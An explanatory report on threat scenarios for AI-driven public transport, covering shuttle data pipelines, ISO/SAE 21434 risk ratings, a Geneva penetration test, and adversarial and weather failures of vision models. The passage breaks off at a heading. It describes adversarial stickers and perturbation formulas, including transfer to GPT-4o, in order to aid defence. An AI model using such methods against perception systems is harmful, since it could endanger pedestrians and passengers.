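# Threat scenarios for AI-enabled autonomous public transport in smart cities and how they are stress-tested

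## Where can wrong data enter a driverless public transport system?

Driverless public transport consists of buses, shuttles and trams that software steers and brakes, usually along a fixed route. Some carry a safety driver, a trained person who can take over at any moment. Others have nobody on board who can drive, and staff in a remote operation centre watch them over a data link and can guide or stop them. The driving software relies on machine learning, in which a program learns to recognise a pedestrian, for instance, from a very large collection of examples rather than from rules written by engineers. The software works on data from cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), navigation satellites and radio messages from the street. If some of that data is wrong, the vehicle can hit someone or stop in the middle of the road. Stopping is usually safer, but it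 leaves passengers without a service.

How far wrong data spreads depends partly on how much data a city's operators share. *Cyber security for Smart Cities* (Lévy-Bencheton and Darra, 2015), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes "connected" cities from "smart" ones. In a connected city, each operator runs its systems from its own control centre and exchanges little with the others. In a smart city, operators pool their data and a city-wide decision process automates tasks across them, so one bad record can reach several services at once.

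### One shuttle line, from camera to brake

Line 301 in Tampere, Finland, is a simple public transport line. An electric shuttle for up to 12 passengers runs nonstop between a housing area and a tram stop in about eight minutes, at no more than 25 km/h, according to *Robot bus*, a page by the regional transport authority, Nysse. If the line also crossed a junction with a traffic light, a camera image of that light would go through a standard sequence of steps in the vehicle. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021) describes this sequence as a chain from sensors and maps to perception, then planning, then action.

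The camera turns light into a grid of numbers many times a second and time-stamps each grid. It can produce a black or repeated image, and mud on the lens or a low sun can also corrupt the data. Fog and spray can reflect lidar's laser pulses and produce points in empty air.

Perception is the software that turns this sensor data into a list of objects, signals and free road space. An entry might be "traffic light, 30 metres ahead, red, 97% confidence". The list can omit a real cyclist, include one who isn't there, or give a real object the wrong label or speed.

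Next, the vehicle needs its own position, because a junction often has several lights and only one of them applies to the bus. Localisation software combines satellite positions, wheel rotations and a comparison of the lidar scan with a stored map. Its result can be three metres off and still look smooth and plausible. Satellite positions can be wrong because tall buildings reflect the signals or because an attacker sends false ones, which is called GNSS spoofing. Map matching can also fail. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that pairing a new landmark with the wrong stored one can cause catastrophic drift in both the map and the position. If the computed position is one lane off, the bus can drive on a green arrow meant for the neighbouring lane, even though its perception software read every lamp correctly. Before a shuttle demonstration in Varaždin, Croatia,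 the organisers therefore calibrated the route map and checked satellite reception on site, according to Interreg Central Europe's *Joint solution 2* (2026).

The planning software chooses the vehicle's path and speed based on the perception system's output. It has no sensors of its own, so wrong perception data can lead it to choose a dangerous path even when its calculations are correct. It also uses stored data, which can be wrong too, such as a speed limit of 50 for a street where the limit is now 30.

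Control software then converts the chosen speed into brake pressure and reads the wheel speed back. If a wheel locks on ice, the measured speed is zero while the shuttle is still sliding. A brake command can also arrive late. At 25 km/h the shuttle covers almost seven metres a second, so a half-second delay adds about 3.5 metres to the stopping distance.

### The parts outside the vehicle

A larger city line would add V2X, which lets vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users exchange radio messages. A traffic light's controller can broadcast the light's current colour and the seconds until it changes, but the countdown could be from the previous cycle, or the correct colour could be assigned to the wrong lane. Roadside cameras can report pedestrians hidden from the bus by a parked lorry, but if a camera's clock is a second slow, the bus places a walking person more than a metre from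 their true position. Another vehicle's V2X unit might falsely report emergency braking, causing the bus to brake unnecessarily.

The remote operation centre receives video and sends back instructions, so data can go wrong in both directions. Tamminen's *Driverless robot bus* (2026), written for the city of Tampere, explains that staff there follow the buses in real time and can intervene. Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) describes a bus in Stavanger, Norway, that sends live video over a 5G network and needs the centre's permission to change lanes or overtake. Sharma and Pursiainen call an arrangement like Tampere's human-on-the-loop (a person can override the machine) and one like Stavanger's human-in-the-loop (the machine cannot proceed without approval). Outdated video delays intervention in Tampere, while in Stavanger an operator could see a road that was empty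 three seconds ago and approve an overtaking manoeuvre, leaving the bus's own sensors as the remaining safeguard.

A city data platform collects road closures, events, timetables and vehicle positions. The bus drives into roadworks if nobody entered the closure, and it keeps avoiding a reopened street if nobody deleted the closure. Lévy-Bencheton and Darra also list banks, energy providers and safety authorities among the organisations that exchange data with transport operators.

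Wrong ticketing data probably poses less risk of injury, but under Nysse's rules the Tampere bus does not depart until every passenger has paid and fastened a seatbelt. A ticket machine that rejects valid cards, or a seatbelt sensor (if the bus has one) that wrongly shows an open buckle, could therefore hold up the line even if the driving software is unaffected.

### Three kinds of wrong input at one traffic light

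Back at the junction, suppose the light is red.

*Malformed input* is data that breaks the expected format or arrives incomplete, corrupted, late or not at all. For example, a frozen camera can keep sending an image from four seconds ago, when the traffic light was still green.

*Incorrect input* has a valid format but false content, whether by accident or by design. For example, low sun can wash out a red traffic light so that the perception system labels it as green, even though the camera is working. The planning system then receives a false entry that is correctly formatted and on time.

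*Adversarial input* is incorrect input designed to make a machine-learning model err. For example, someone might stick a patterned film on the signal housing so that a person still sees red but the model outputs green. Dede and colleagues give paint on the road and stickers on a stop sign as typical examples, and note that the attacker may not need access to the vehicle's internal systems. A forged radio message that the signal is green is a borderline case. If ordinary software reads the message, without machine learning, the input is deliberately incorrect but not adversarial.

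A format check compares data with rules that engineers wrote in advance. For example, an image must have a set number of pixels, a time stamp less than a tenth of a second old, and a matching checksum (a number computed from the data to reveal corruption). None of these rules requires knowledge of the street. The frozen image fails on its time stamp. If the faulty camera puts fresh time stamps on the old picture, comparing each image with the previous one still reveals the fault, because sensor noise means two genuine images are almost never identical in every pixel.

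The glare image and the image of the altered signal pass all of these rules. To find the error, the vehicle needs a second source of information, such as the controller's radio message or the movement of cross traffic. If the camera detects green but the radio message reports red, at least one is wrong, but the vehicle can't tell which to trust from the disagreement alone. A digital signature proves who sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but a faulty controller can still sign a false colour.

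Adversarial inputs are even harder to detect, because the attacker can choose one that passes the checks. Dede and colleagues tried two attacks on a traffic-sign recognition model. In one, a small change to every pixel made the model detect more than 100 signs in a scene with two. A simple limit on the number of signs would catch that error, since no street has 100 signs in one view. In the other, a sticker-like pattern made the model read a "keep right" sign as "priority road". The limit would not catch this error, because "priority road" is an ordinary sign and the pattern does not flood the scene with false detections.

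One can also sort problems by cause. Sharma and Pursiainen call vulnerabilities exogenous if they come from the environment or an attacker, endogenous if they come from inside the machine, such as worn hardware or software defects, and mixed if they combine the two, as when glare passes through a scratched lens. The cause matters for repairs and for blame, but the form of the input determines which check could catch it.

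### Safe stops, stress tests and resilience

When its data sources conflict, the bus can fall back on a *safe stop*, which means halting in the safest place it can reach. Regulations call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. A lay-by is a much safer place to stop than a tunnel or a tram track, but a bus with a wrong position may not be able to tell them apart.

The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive itself. Most current services aim for Level 4 automation, in which the vehicle needs no human to take over while it stays inside that domain. The vehicle also needs data to recognise the limits of the domain. If a rain sensor reads "dry" in a downpour, the bus keeps driving in weather it was not approved for.

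*Vulnerable road users* are people in traffic who are not protected by a vehicle body, such as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. Bus passengers become part of this group when they step off the bus.

A *stress test* exposes a system to a severe but plausible disturbance and compares its behaviour with limits set in advance. Testers might freeze the bus's camera feed for two seconds as it approaches a junction and require it to halt before the stop line. They must set this limit before the test because otherwise they could call almost any outcome a pass.

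*Resilience* is broader than safety. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a shift in infrastructure policy from preventing risks towards the capacity to absorb shocks, recover and adapt. For a bus line, one can track how the functionality level falls and recovers. This level is the share of normal service the line delivers at a given moment. A shuttle that stops for ten minutes at every unclear traffic light may never hurt anyone, but its line would still have poor resilience.

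### How a bus differs from a private car

City buses usually carry standing passengers, whereas people in cars sit and wear seatbelts. If a bus brakes hard for a phantom obstacle, standing passengers can be thrown to the floor even though the bus hits nothing. Tampere avoids this problem by not allowing passengers to stand. This limits each vehicle to 12 passengers, and wheelchair users can't ride because the current model has neither a ramp nor enough space.

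Hard braking also endangers traffic behind. On 25 May 2026, an automated bus in Gothenburg, Sweden, had been carrying passengers for about an hour when an amphibious tour bus came towards it, close to the centre line. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarises the internal investigation by Vy, the operator. The safety driver braked lightly, then the automated system braked hard from 27 km/h, stopping the bus in 2.84 seconds at an average deceleration of about 2.6 metres per second squared. A tram 12 metres behind, travelling at 28 km/h, hit the bus at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously injured. In July, Tu.no reported that inquiries did not blame the automated system. Vy's report, which the Swedish transport agency released in late November, is less clear-cut, finding that the tram probably followed too closely but that the braking may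 have disrupted traffic. A false obstacle at the same spot could have had the same effect, although the tour bus was real and this was not obviously a case of wrong data.

A bus also has to stop at fixed places, often in crowded streets where people step off the kerb without warning, while a robotaxi can pick a quieter corner. The bus timetable is public, so an attacker knows where the bus will be and when. Nysse warns that staff at the monitoring centre have only a limited view of the area around stops and may not notice people who arrive late.

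Without a driver, nobody at the front notices a red light or a coat caught in the door. Tampere instead provides an audio and video link, an emergency phone and a stop button. These work well only if a passenger or remote operator spots the trouble in time.

Finally, many vehicles share one control centre. The head of Applied Autonomy, which supplies Stavanger's control software, told Autonomous Vehicle International that the system lets one remote operator oversee several vehicles. This makes economic sense, but it also means that a failed video link or an overloaded operator affects them all. Tu.no's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026) reports that robotaxi fleets already have the same structure, with staff in distant control rooms watching many cars at a time. During the Fourth of July celebrations in San Francisco this year, several cars of the American company Waymo got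 stuck in heavy traffic until their batteries ran out and had to be towed. A situation that affects many vehicles in the same place can therefore disable them without any false data.

### Services in late 2026

Robotaxis operate on a much larger scale than driverless buses. Waymo's driverless service had reached 14 cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October the company had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Little of this experience covers standing passengers or fixed stops, so it is weaker evidence about buses than readers might infer from these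 numbers.

Only a few European bus services have dropped the safety driver. Tampere's did so on 24 June 2026, as Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) confirmed that day. The operator's contract ran until 15 November, according to the City of Tampere's *Autonomous transport trial now starts with a charge* (2025), so the service may have changed since. In July, Tu.no announced Stavanger's bus as the first in Europe without a safety driver, although Tampere's had dropped its driver in June. The Stavanger service was due to start later in July, with an attendant still on board to help passengers. Its permit covers only selected sections of the route, according to Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed*. At Zurich Airport, two shuttles run on the airport's own grounds without a human monitor, according to Borrás's *Zürich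 Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle* (2026).

Elsewhere, a safety operator usually still rides in the vehicle. Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia offers free shared rides in Hamburg with safety operators on board, Popa (2026) reported in July in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*. In Luxembourg, the ride-hailing company Bolt runs five vehicles with safety operators and, as of late November, no public passengers, according to Browning (2026) in *Bolt starts self-driving operations in Luxembourg*. British law still requires someone in the driving seat of Cambridge's trial buses, the transport journalist Wolmar (2026) writes in *The useless bus*. Wolmar also doubts that such buses will ever save money once the operator has paid for sensors and a monitoring team.

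New lines are still appearing. La Vie Zine's *Seoul launches driverless night bus along Cheonggye Stream* (2026) describes a night bus without a steering wheel, and Munich planned to put a self-driving electric bus with passengers into regular city traffic from mid-November, according to the news agency report *Fahren ohne Fahrer* (2026). In Gothenburg, by contrast, the authorities withdrew the bus's permit after the collision, and the transport company Västtrafik has since given up the city-centre pilot. Tu.no's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss* quotes its project leader, who concluded that traffic in the centre is too complex for the current technology.

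## How is a threat scenario written?

A shuttle line can receive wrong data in far more ways than anyone could test, so analysts first list the possibilities and rank them. Each entry is a *threat scenario*, a written account of who or what introduces wrong data, where it enters, what the system then does and who is harmed.

For deliberate attacks, the main method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which comes from ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), a standard engineers usually call ISO/SAE 21434. Krzeszewski's *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025) reports that the working group behind the standard is preparing a second edition. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) reports that the group is also preparing companion documents on assurance levels and security testing.

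### From a red light to a risk value

In one example scenario, a shuttle recognises traffic lights by camera alone and misreads a red light as green at a pedestrian crossing. The ratings here are illustrative, since real ones would depend on the vehicle and the street.

The analysis starts with a list of *assets*, meaning the parts, data and functions worth protecting. For each asset, analysts note which property matters: confidentiality (outsiders can't read it), integrity (nobody has altered it) or availability (it is there when needed). Here the asset is the signal colour that perception passes to planning, and the property is integrity.

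Analysts next write the *damage scenario*, in which the shuttle drives through on red and hits someone on the crossing. They rate its impact on safety, finances, operations and privacy separately, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A collision at 25 km/h can kill a pedestrian, so the safety impact is severe. Compensation claims and a suspended line might make the financial and operational impacts major, while the privacy impact is negligible. It makes sense to use the worst rating for the whole scenario, because a negligible privacy impact doesn't make the collision any less serious.

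ISO/SAE 21434 uses "threat scenario" more narrowly, to mean a statement of how an asset loses a security property. Here, it could be "planning receives a false signal colour". *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) recommends leaving the technique out of this statement and describing it in the *attack path*, the sequence of steps that leads to the threat. This helps because one threat can have several paths, and a defence may block only some of them. In one path, an attacker designs a pattern that makes the vision model output "green", attaches it to the signal housing unnoticed, and leaves it there until the shuttle arrives at a red light.

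Analysts then rate how feasible each path is. The standard doesn't prescribe a method, but the most detailed of its three examples adds up points for five factors. More points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou list these values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
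| Knowledge of the system | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Suppose making the pattern takes up to a month (4 points) and requires an expert (6), restricted information about the vision model (3) and standard equipment (0). The signal stands in a public street, but passers-by might notice someone tampering with it, so the window of opportunity is moderate (4). The total is 17. Up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low, so this attack has medium feasibility.

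A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. For severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high. The misread red light therefore gets a 4. Lower impacts give lower values. In the worked examples of *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), major impact with high feasibility gives 4, and moderate impact with medium feasibility gives 2.

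Finally, someone has to decide what to do about the risk. The operator could avoid it by routing the shuttle around the junction, share it with an insurer, retain it, or reduce it, for example by giving the shuttle a second source for the signal colour.

### The same crossing with V2X

Suppose the traffic light now also broadcasts its colour by V2X. How much this helps depends on what the shuttle does when the camera reading and the radio message conflict, or when the message is missing. The table compares three designs with the original shuttle. The ratings are again illustrative, and the impact is severe in every case.

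| | Camera only | Both must show green | Camera suffices if message is missing | Message overrides camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack path | Pattern | Pattern and false message | Pattern and radio jamming | False message |
| Elapsed time | 4 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Window | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 21 | 25 |
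| Feasibility | medium | very low | low | very low |
| **Risk value** | **4** | **2** | **3** | **2** |

If both sources must show green, the attacker has to fool two unrelated systems at once, and the risk value falls from 4 to 2. But any disagreement between the sources stops the shuttle, so someone who only wants to disrupt the service can do so by interfering with one source, which is much easier. That threat has moderate impact and high feasibility, which gives it a risk value of 3.

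An operator might therefore let the shuttle rely on its camera whenever the radio message is missing. An attacker can then jam the radio, leaving the shuttle with only its camera. The attacker can still falsify both sources, but that path no longer affects the rating because, as *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains, a threat's value is set by its most feasible path. If analysts count a jammer as standard equipment, the total is 17 again and V2X has not reduced the risk.

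Letting the message override the camera may suit a street with low sun, and it makes the pattern useless, but it also means that a false message is enough for an attack. Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues point out in *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems* that a message with a valid signature can still be false. If someone published a flaw in the signal controller, a proficient attacker might need only a week and public information. The total would then drop from 25 to 12, and the risk value would rise from 2 to 5, which is worse than with the camera alone.

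### A real shuttle in Geneva

A University of Geneva team carried out such an analysis on a real vehicle as part of AVENUE, an EU-funded project on automated city shuttles. *Symbiotic Analysis of Security Assessment and Penetration Tests* (Benyahya, Bergerat and colleagues, 2023) describes a shuttle for 15 passengers that drove at an average of 18 km/h within a 38-hectare area, with a safety operator on board. The team rated seven assets: the mobile-network antenna, the satellite-navigation antenna, the cameras, a gyroscope, the lidars, the odometer and the on-board computer. They produced 27 scenarios using STRIDE, a checklist named after six kinds of attack: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

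Five of the 35 attack paths in their results received the highest risk value. Two involved sending the vehicle false data over the mobile network, and three involved physical access to the on-board computer, which was poorly protected because the vehicle was still a prototype. The team recommended shielding the computer and encrypting and authenticating the data link. Most attacks on the cameras and lidars received a risk value of only 3, because a slow shuttle on a quiet route would probably stop. The team warned that stopping in denser traffic could endanger people.

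Some of the ratings look too low. For altered communications, the team rated the safety, financial and operational impacts severe and the privacy impact negligible, but rated the overall impact only "major". Using the most severe category rating as the overall rating would have raised two attack paths from 4 to 5.

The team then ran penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that look for weaknesses. They tried four wireless attacks on the parked shuttle, without access to its logs:

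- **False satellite signals** had no visible effect in six trials, although a phone and a tablet used for comparison accepted the false position. The team couldn't tell whether the shuttle had rejected the signals or never received them.
- **Jamming the satellite signals** made the comparison devices lose their position. The team concluded that an attacker could block the service this way, because the shuttle is set to stop immediately when it loses the signal.
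- **A fake mobile antenna** captured only encrypted data, and the transport operator's staff confirmed that the link to the manufacturer's servers was encrypted from end to end.
- **Jamming the mobile network** did not push the shuttle onto an older, less secure network. It simply reported that it had no connection.

The results for the mobile connection are encouraging, but the team tested none of the five attack paths with the highest risk rating, 5. It chose four attacks that were cheap and easy to carry out unseen. It rated three of them 3 and the fourth, satellite jamming, 1. The team rated the impact of jamming as negligible, even though it concluded that jamming could halt the whole service.

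The ratings also assumed that a safety operator could take over. Benyahya and colleagues write that a moderate risk in such a vehicle could become severe in a vehicle without a human driver, and that the method leaves this adjustment to expert opinion. Analysts would therefore have to redo the ratings for a service like Tampere's, which has no safety driver.

### The PRISSMA catalogue

The report by Cassou-Mounat and colleagues comes from PRISSMA, a French research project on the safety and security of automated mobility that ran from 2021 to 2024. Its threat catalogue covers the vehicle and many other assets, including traffic management, roadside equipment, ticketing and the servers that distribute new AI models. For each asset, the authors consider attackers in seven positions: using radio signals, operating a rogue V2X unit, on the internet, at the roadside, inside the vehicle's network,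 misusing an ordinary user's access, or misusing an administrator's access.

The French catalogue differs most from the Geneva study in what it counts as an asset. Benyahya and colleagues listed hardware and found that they could not assess the automation as a single asset. The French catalogue includes functions such as environment perception and marks those that are likely to use AI. The misread red light therefore fits easily into the catalogue as a roadside attack on environment perception. The catalogue also covers someone who tampers with the vision model on the developer's servers, whereas the Geneva analysis concentrated on the vehicle itself.

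The project assigns each pairing of asset and attacker one of three outcomes rather than a risk value: it develops a dedicated technical test, relies on ordinary security audits, or leaves the pairing out. The choice depends on impact, feasibility and how hard the protection is to test. This is more useful to someone planning tests than a number from 1 to 5, but a threat can drop out partly because its protection is hard to test. The project also gives no formulas and calls its choices an "educated expert estimation", so readers can't recalculate the French ratings or dispute individual points, as they can with the Geneva ratings (the privacy score, for example).

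### How reliable are the ratings?

Point totals depend on analysts' judgement, even though they look objective. In the camera-only example, suppose one analyst thinks the pattern would take three weeks to develop and another thinks five. The first assigns 4 points for time, which gives a total of 17 and a risk value of 4. The second assigns 17 points for time, which gives a total of 30 and a risk value of 2. Breier and Hou also cite industry analysts who found that the points method gives inconsistent results and that people understand "window of opportunity" very differently.

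Studies from other fields give a rough idea of how far raters agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one level in 96.7%, though two people choosing at random would be within one level 62.5% of the time. Raters did better in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol. Eight people used a shared rubric after two practice examples, and their ratings led to the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases. Practice and precise definitions may well help vehicle analysts too, though neither study tested this.

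The choice of method can matter even more than the choice of points. One of the standard's other two example methods looks only at how the attacker reaches the system, and rates anything that requires physical access as very low in feasibility. The remaining one multiplies scores for access (V), complexity (C), required privileges (P) and user interaction (U):

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

For physical access, V is 0.20, and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556. E therefore can't exceed 0.91, and any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. By either method, the three attacks on the Geneva shuttle's computer would have dropped from the highest risk value to 2, or to 1 in the team's slightly different matrix. An analyst who wanted a reassuring result could therefore get one through the choice of method alone.

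Ratings also go out of date. Breier and Hou describe an attack that disturbs a chip with an electromagnetic pulse while it checks its software. The first attacker needs months of preparation and scores 27 points, a very low feasibility rating. Once the method is public, a follower with unlimited access to the hardware scores 11, a high feasibility rating. Because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, they recommend rating such attacks for the follower from the start, unless there is evidence that the preparation has to be repeated for each unit.

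AI tools could have a similar effect without anyone publishing an attack. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI and the security of critical infrastructure, including transport. They conclude that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs and speeds up parts of an attack, but that attackers still need access to the target and operational judgement. The evidence was strongest for attacks in which AI assists people, and weaker for attacks that AI carries out on its own. Their literature search ended in January 2026, so the review does not cover what newer models have made possible.

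In the red-light example, such help might let a proficient attacker do in a week what would otherwise take an expert a month. The total would fall from 17 to 11, and the risk value would rise from 4 to 5, even though the shuttle had not changed. Breier and Hou also cite research on machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that an attacker's effort can't be expressed as a single value. Analysts should probably record a range of plausible ratings and set a date to reassess them.

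### Errors that nobody intended

If low sun makes the red light look green, the pedestrian faces the same danger as if a patterned film had done it. But there is no attacker whose expertise, equipment and window of opportunity could be assessed, so a security analysis would not include the problem.

Engineers use a different standard for such cases, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It deals with hazards from *functional insufficiencies*, where the system works as built but its specification or performance isn't good enough for the situation. It excludes cyberattacks, and it leaves faults such as a broken camera to a third standard, ISO 26262. It does cover foreseeable misuse and remote operation, according to the Swedish edition, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*, so the remote operator in Stavanger who approves an overtaking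 manoeuvre would fall within its scope. It also covers the weaknesses of AI components, which ISO 26262 does not cover well, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains.

The analysis traces how a *triggering condition* in the surroundings activates an insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar with a narrow field of view. It works on a straight road, but on a bend it detects a slower vehicle ahead too late.

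At the pedestrian crossing, the triggering condition is low sun behind the signal. There could be a performance insufficiency, if the vision model is unreliable with backlit lamps. There could also be a specification insufficiency, if nobody defined what the shuttle should do when it can't reliably identify the colour. The hazardous behaviour is continuing to drive, which causes harm only if someone is on the crossing.

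Analysts therefore need to know how often the trigger occurs and how often people are exposed when it does. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the two may not be independent. In an invented example, glare affects 1% of the shuttle's approaches to a red light, and people are on the crossing in 10% of all such approaches. If the two were independent, they would coincide once in 1,000 approaches. If the glare comes just as a nearby school lets out, when people are on the crossing half the time, they coincide once in 200. This fivefold difference shows why city-wide averages can mislead.

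Testers can turn this analysis into test scenarios by adding triggering conditions to the operational design domain. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) adds only one condition at first, so that the cause of any failure is clear. A later round would have to combine conditions, since a slightly dirty lens may cause trouble only when the sun is low.

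Deliberate and accidental causes can also combine. For example, a pattern on the signal housing might fool the camera only in low sun. Security analysts who assume normal light would underrate the pattern, and safety analysts would never consider it. *Security-Informed Safety Analysis of Autonomous Transport Systems Considering AI-Powered Cyberattacks and Protection* (Illiashenko, Kharchenko and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by analysing failures and intrusions together. It develops the method for drones, ships and satellites, so a shuttle operator would have to adapt it.

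## What do wrong inputs do to the machine learning?

The patterned film and the low sun in the red-light scenario are dangerous only if they change the output of the shuttle's vision model. That model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with millions of numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. Afterwards, the model applies the same arithmetic to any image of the right size and produces an answer, even if the image is random noise.

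### Why there is always an answer

Suppose the network has to classify a traffic light as red, amber or green. Its last layer produces three raw scores, r, a and g, and a formula called softmax turns them into percentages:

p(red) = eʳ / (eʳ + eᵃ + eᵍ)

With raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, red gets about 94%. The three percentages add up to 100% for every image, even a photograph of a brick wall. Engineers can add a fourth class for "not a traffic light", but the network learns that class from the examples they collected, so it can still label a new kind of irrelevant image "green".

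Object detectors, which draw boxes around pedestrians and vehicles, score many candidate boxes and discard those below a threshold. A black camera image usually produces an empty list of boxes, and so does a clear road. The planning software can't tell the two apart unless something else reports that the camera has failed.

### Why confidence is a poor alarm

One safeguard is to have the vehicle slow down whenever the model's confidence is low. This works only if the confidence scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the detections scored at 90% are real. Engineers can check this on images that resemble the training set, but the scores may not stay calibrated in other conditions. Softmax bases confidence on how far one raw score is ahead of the others, not on how familiar the image is, so an unfamiliar image can still get a high score.

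Missed objects are a worse problem, because an object that the detector never reports has no confidence score to check. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured how often YOLOv8x, a general-purpose detector, missed objects. They set its threshold so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Lower thresholds brought the misses back to 20% but caused 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A detector trained on night driving would probably do better, but its engineers would still have to trade missed objects against false alarms.

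Taylor and colleagues propose making that choice explicit. Let λ be the number of false alarms an operator would accept to avoid one missed object, and p the probability that a detected object is real. Discarding the detection has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Keeping it is therefore the better choice whenever

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

An operator who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss should keep every detection that has at least a 10% probability of being real. This rule works if the probability is correct, but a correct probability is hard to get in unfamiliar weather.

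### How an attacker searches for an error

The standard definition of an adversarial input is a maximisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

- **x** is the original input, such as the camera image of a red light.
- **δ** is the change the attacker adds to it, one number per pixel and colour.
- **f** is the model, with its weights fixed.
- **y** is the correct answer, "red".
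- **L** is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is −ln p(y). If the model gives "red" 94%, the loss is 0.06, and if it gives "red" 1%, the loss is 4.6.
- **‖δ‖** is the size of the change, often defined as the largest change to any single pixel value.
- **ε** is the limit on that size, usually small enough that a person wouldn't notice the difference.

The attacker raises the loss by adjusting the image, using the same calculus that training uses to lower it by adjusting the weights. Small changes can be enough because an image has so many pixels. If it has a million and each change shifts a raw score by 0.00001 in the same direction, the total shift is 10, which would be enough to put green ahead of red in the earlier example, where red led by 4 to 0.

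Someone with a sticker can't edit every pixel, and doesn't know exactly where the bus will be when its camera takes the picture. The formula for a physical pattern therefore confines the change to a patch and averages over many views:

maximise E[P(y* | A(x, t, q))] over q

Here q is the pattern, x is a street scene, and t is a random change in distance, angle or light. The function A pastes the pattern into the scene, y* is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and E is the average over all scenes and changes. A pattern that works from many angles is harder to find than one that works in a single image.

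Both searches are easiest for an attacker who has a copy of the model. Without one, the attacker can design the input on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested this with models that combine vision and language, mainly on image-editing tasks. Their pixel changes misled the model they were designed for in 85% to 94% of cases. The same changes misled a second model, InternVL, in 3% to 14%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in at most about 1%. Keeping a bus's model secret therefore helps, but it is a weak defence if the supplier built the model from a public one.

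### Rain, darkness and a dirty lens

A model can fail in bad weather without anyone designing an attack. Researchers measure these failures with corruption benchmarks, which use either clean images with artificial fog, noise or blur added, or real photographs taken in poor conditions.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 real photographs of clear daytime scenes and tested them, without any adjustment, on 3,134 photographs of fog, rain, snow and night from another collection. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The largest drop was 62.9%, at night, which would take a detector from a score of 60 in clear weather to about 22. Averaged over all four conditions, the weakest model, DETR, kept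 69% of its clear-weather accuracy.

Detection performance dropped most for buses and least for cars, which is a problem for a city where automated buses share lanes and stops. But the test images contained only 348 buses, 23 of them in fog, so the ranking is uncertain. Some of the drop may also come from different streets and cameras rather than the weather, since the researchers didn't test the detectors on clear-weather images from the second collection. A real operator would also train on rain and darkness. The study is best read as a measure of what happens in conditions the training data didn't cover, as might occur in a city's first heavy snowfall.

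Water on the lens can impair detection more than rain in the air. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports a small outdoor test in which pedestrian detection fell from 100% with a dry lens to 8.3% in rain. An air jet that blew the drops away raised detection to 41.6%.

Weather and tampering also interact, as with the pattern that works only in low sun. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combined an altered stop sign with glare, fog and low light. Detection became erratic, and even small changes in the sun's height had a large effect. Testing an altered sign only at noon could easily miss the conditions that make it dangerous.

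### False signs

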